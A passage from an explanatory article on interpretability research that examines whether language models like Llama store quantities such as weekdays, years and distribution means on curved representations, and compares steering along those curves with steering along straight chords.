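| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

In the last three tasks, the search included a small penalty for vectors whose length differed from that of the two endpoints. Vectors on a straight path across the curve are shorter, so the penalty itself favours an arc. The weekday search had no such penalty, so its result is the cleanest of the four.

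All of this happens late in the model, in tasks where the answer is the quantity itself. The last four layers are evidently suited to turning vectors near the curve into words. These results don't show whether earlier layers compute with the curve, and Wurgaft and colleagues list steering such intermediate quantities as future work. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that use of the curve may differ by layer. In tasks with months, weekdays and clock times, edits that changed only a vector's angle worked consistently in later layers when they were built around the answer, but had little effect in any layer when they were built around the inputs.

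### Steering in short steps

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) steered the same Llama model at layer 19 through ranges of temperatures, ages, colours, days and years. They divided each range into five to ten bins, averaged the vectors in each bin and moved in straight segments from one average to the next. As they steered towards higher temperatures, the model's next word shifted from "freezing" towards "burning", and other outputs changed just as smoothly.

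The experiment didn't test a long chord for comparison, so the result shows only that short chords work, as they would on any smooth curve. The method also added each displacement to a prompt from the middle of the range without replacing that prompt's own value. On a bent encoding, this moves the vector along a shifted copy of the curve. If the outputs are still smooth, later layers must work even when the vector is some distance from the original curve.

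When testing years, the experiment tracked only the tokens "17" to "21", which give the century. If each of the 199 prompts about years covers one year, a bin spans 20 to 40 years. The outputs therefore can't show whether 1957 comes between 1956 and 1958.

Bhalla and colleagues describe the shape for years as a helix and the shape for ages as a line, yet at layer 28 chord steering strayed further on the ages task than on any other. The difference in prompts may fully explain this. But by layer 28 the model also has to select one of 91 numbers, which favours spreading the ages apart. The shape for a quantity could be nearly straight while the model stores it and strongly curved just before the model outputs it.

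### What a dictionary of straight directions does to a curve

That study is mainly about how a sparse autoencoder's dictionary represents a curve. A small, fixed group of entries (three for a helix) can span the space that contains the curve, with strengths that vary from value to value. Alternatively, each entry can cover one stretch of the curve and stay inactive elsewhere, like the features for Haiku's character counts.

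On artificial data in which each vector was the sum of four known shapes, compact groups of entries appeared when the autoencoder used about four entries per vector. When it used more, each shape was divided among the extra entries. Bhalla and colleagues found the same division in Llama, across five autoencoder designs with 32,768 or 65,536 entries. Reconstructing a shape took many more entries than the shape has dimensions, and the entries covered overlapping stretches of it. On the curve for calendar years, some entries tracked the decade, while others tracked the last digit and became active every ten years. Part of this curve therefore reflects how people write years rather than when the years fall.

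Finding a separate feature for each decade is therefore not evidence against a continuous timeline. Strengthening one feature pushes the vector in a fixed direction, so the vector soon leaves the curve. Bhalla and colleagues think this is why steering with single features is often unreliable.

They also question the usual way of finding such groups, which is to group entries by cosine similarity, as Engels and colleagues had done. This method failed to recover the sets of entries for days, colours and temperatures. Statistics of which entries are active together separated the three sets much better.

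### A probe whose direction turns

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied how a model represents the mean of a distribution when the text never states it. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers from 0 to 999, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely matched the distribution. The vectors for means from 300 to 700, in steps of 50, formed a curve.

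A classifier with one weight vector per mean was right 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. The weight vectors changed direction gradually as the mean increased. A probe trained to separate 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs of higher means. Sarfati and colleagues take this poor transfer as a sign of curvature and conclude that no single direction works across the whole range.

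Both observations could arise on a straight line. A threshold between 300 and 350 puts 450 and 500 on the same side, so accuracy drops to 50% unless the threshold moves too. The turning has a similar explanation, because the classifier had no constant terms. Suppose the vectors were $c + \mu d$, with $c$ and $d$ perpendicular and of length 1. These lie on a line, and the weights

$$w_{m} = m\,d - \frac{m^2}{2}\,c$$

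give the score $m\mu - m^2/2$, which is highest for the correct mean, $m = \mu$. The direction of $w_m$ turns as $m$ grows, although the encoding is straight.

The steering experiment is better evidence. Sarfati and colleagues moved last-layer vectors from a mean of 300 towards 700 and looked at the output when its mean reached 500. Its standard deviation stayed near 100 along the curve but became much larger along the chord.

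That wasn't bound to happen. Apart from a final rescaling, the last layer's scores are weighted sums of the vector, so the midpoint of a chord averages two sets of log probabilities. For exact normal distributions the average is

$$-\frac{(x-300)^2 + (x-700)^2}{4\cdot 100^2} = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot 100^2} - 2,$$

which is again a normal distribution with the right mean and a standard deviation of 100. The chord would have worked perfectly. Its failure suggests that the model's probabilities far from the mean don't follow the normal curve.

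Steering along a fixed direction, from the probe's weights for 300 to those for 700, pushed the outputs away from the intended shape. Following the turning directions preserved the standard deviation, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### Off the curve can mean uncertain

Vectors off the curve may still be meaningful. When the numbers in the prompt switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's output distribution quickly moved to the new mean, but it first widened and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So the model's own vectors produce wide distributions for a while when the evidence changes.

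Something similar happens with weekdays in Llama 3.1 70B. Wurgaft and colleagues asked this larger model to add as many as 20 days to a weekday, which made it less certain of the answer. The answers still formed circles, but the circles for larger sums were shifted along another dimension, so together they formed a curved cylinder. The middle of a chord may likewise represent uncertainty between two days. This would still be evidence against a straight encoding, which cannot distinguish "Tuesday or Wednesday" from "Monday or Thursday".

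### Positions, places and years

Weekdays, months and ages involve time, but the other quantities in these language-model experiments (letters, temperatures, colours and the mean of a distribution) are not times, places or positions. The three main studies also come from overlapping teams at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and the only language models they steered were Llama models.

The closest thing to a map is an artificial one made by Wurgaft and colleagues. They assigned words such as "film" and "rain" to the points of a 5-by-5 grid, or of a 9-by-9 cylinder, which has the shape of a map whose longitude wraps around. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B a random walk of 2,048 words between neighbouring points. The model's vectors formed a bent sheet. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the predicted position in that direction and left the other coordinate nearly unchanged,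 whereas steering straight across skipped the points in between. But Llama learned these positions from the prompt, so the result is weak evidence about how it stores real cities.

Their remaining experiment used a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The vectors for the car's position form a curve whose two ends lie close together, yet a linear probe recovers the position with an $R^2$ of about 0.95. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. Steering straight across, along a chord, produced frames with a blurred car, followed by a jump. A linear probe can therefore recover a variable accurately even when steering in a straight line between its values fails.

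Straight steering works in some cases. Gurnee and Tegmark changed the decade that Llama-2 predicted for famous works by setting one neuron's activation to a fixed value, which adds a multiple of one fixed direction to the residual stream. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) shifted a model's choice of sentence structure by editing vectors along a direction for verb bias, which is how strongly a verb prefers certain structures.

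Two earlier experiments are closer to the case of years and coordinates, but neither compares steering along a curve with steering straight across it. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) moves entity vectors along straight directions for numeric properties and tests whether larger steps change the model's answer more. The representation could pass this test even if it were an arc, because a weighted sum preserves order along a chord. *More than Correlation* (2023) uses probes for latitude and longitude to push the vector for a city such as Tokyo towards Buenos Aires, then checks whether a separately trained classifier predicts Argentina. This tests only the destination, not the places along the way, and it measures the classifier's prediction rather than the model's own answer.

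None of these experiments steers individual years or real cities along both a curve and a chord. For release dates, one could move a song's vector from 1950 to 2020 along each path and ask the model for the decade at each step. For cities, the route would also depend on whether the model's map is flat or a globe. The halfway point between Tokyo and Los Angeles is near Sfax in Tunisia on a flat map of latitude and longitude, while on a globe both the surface path and the chord cross the North Pacific.
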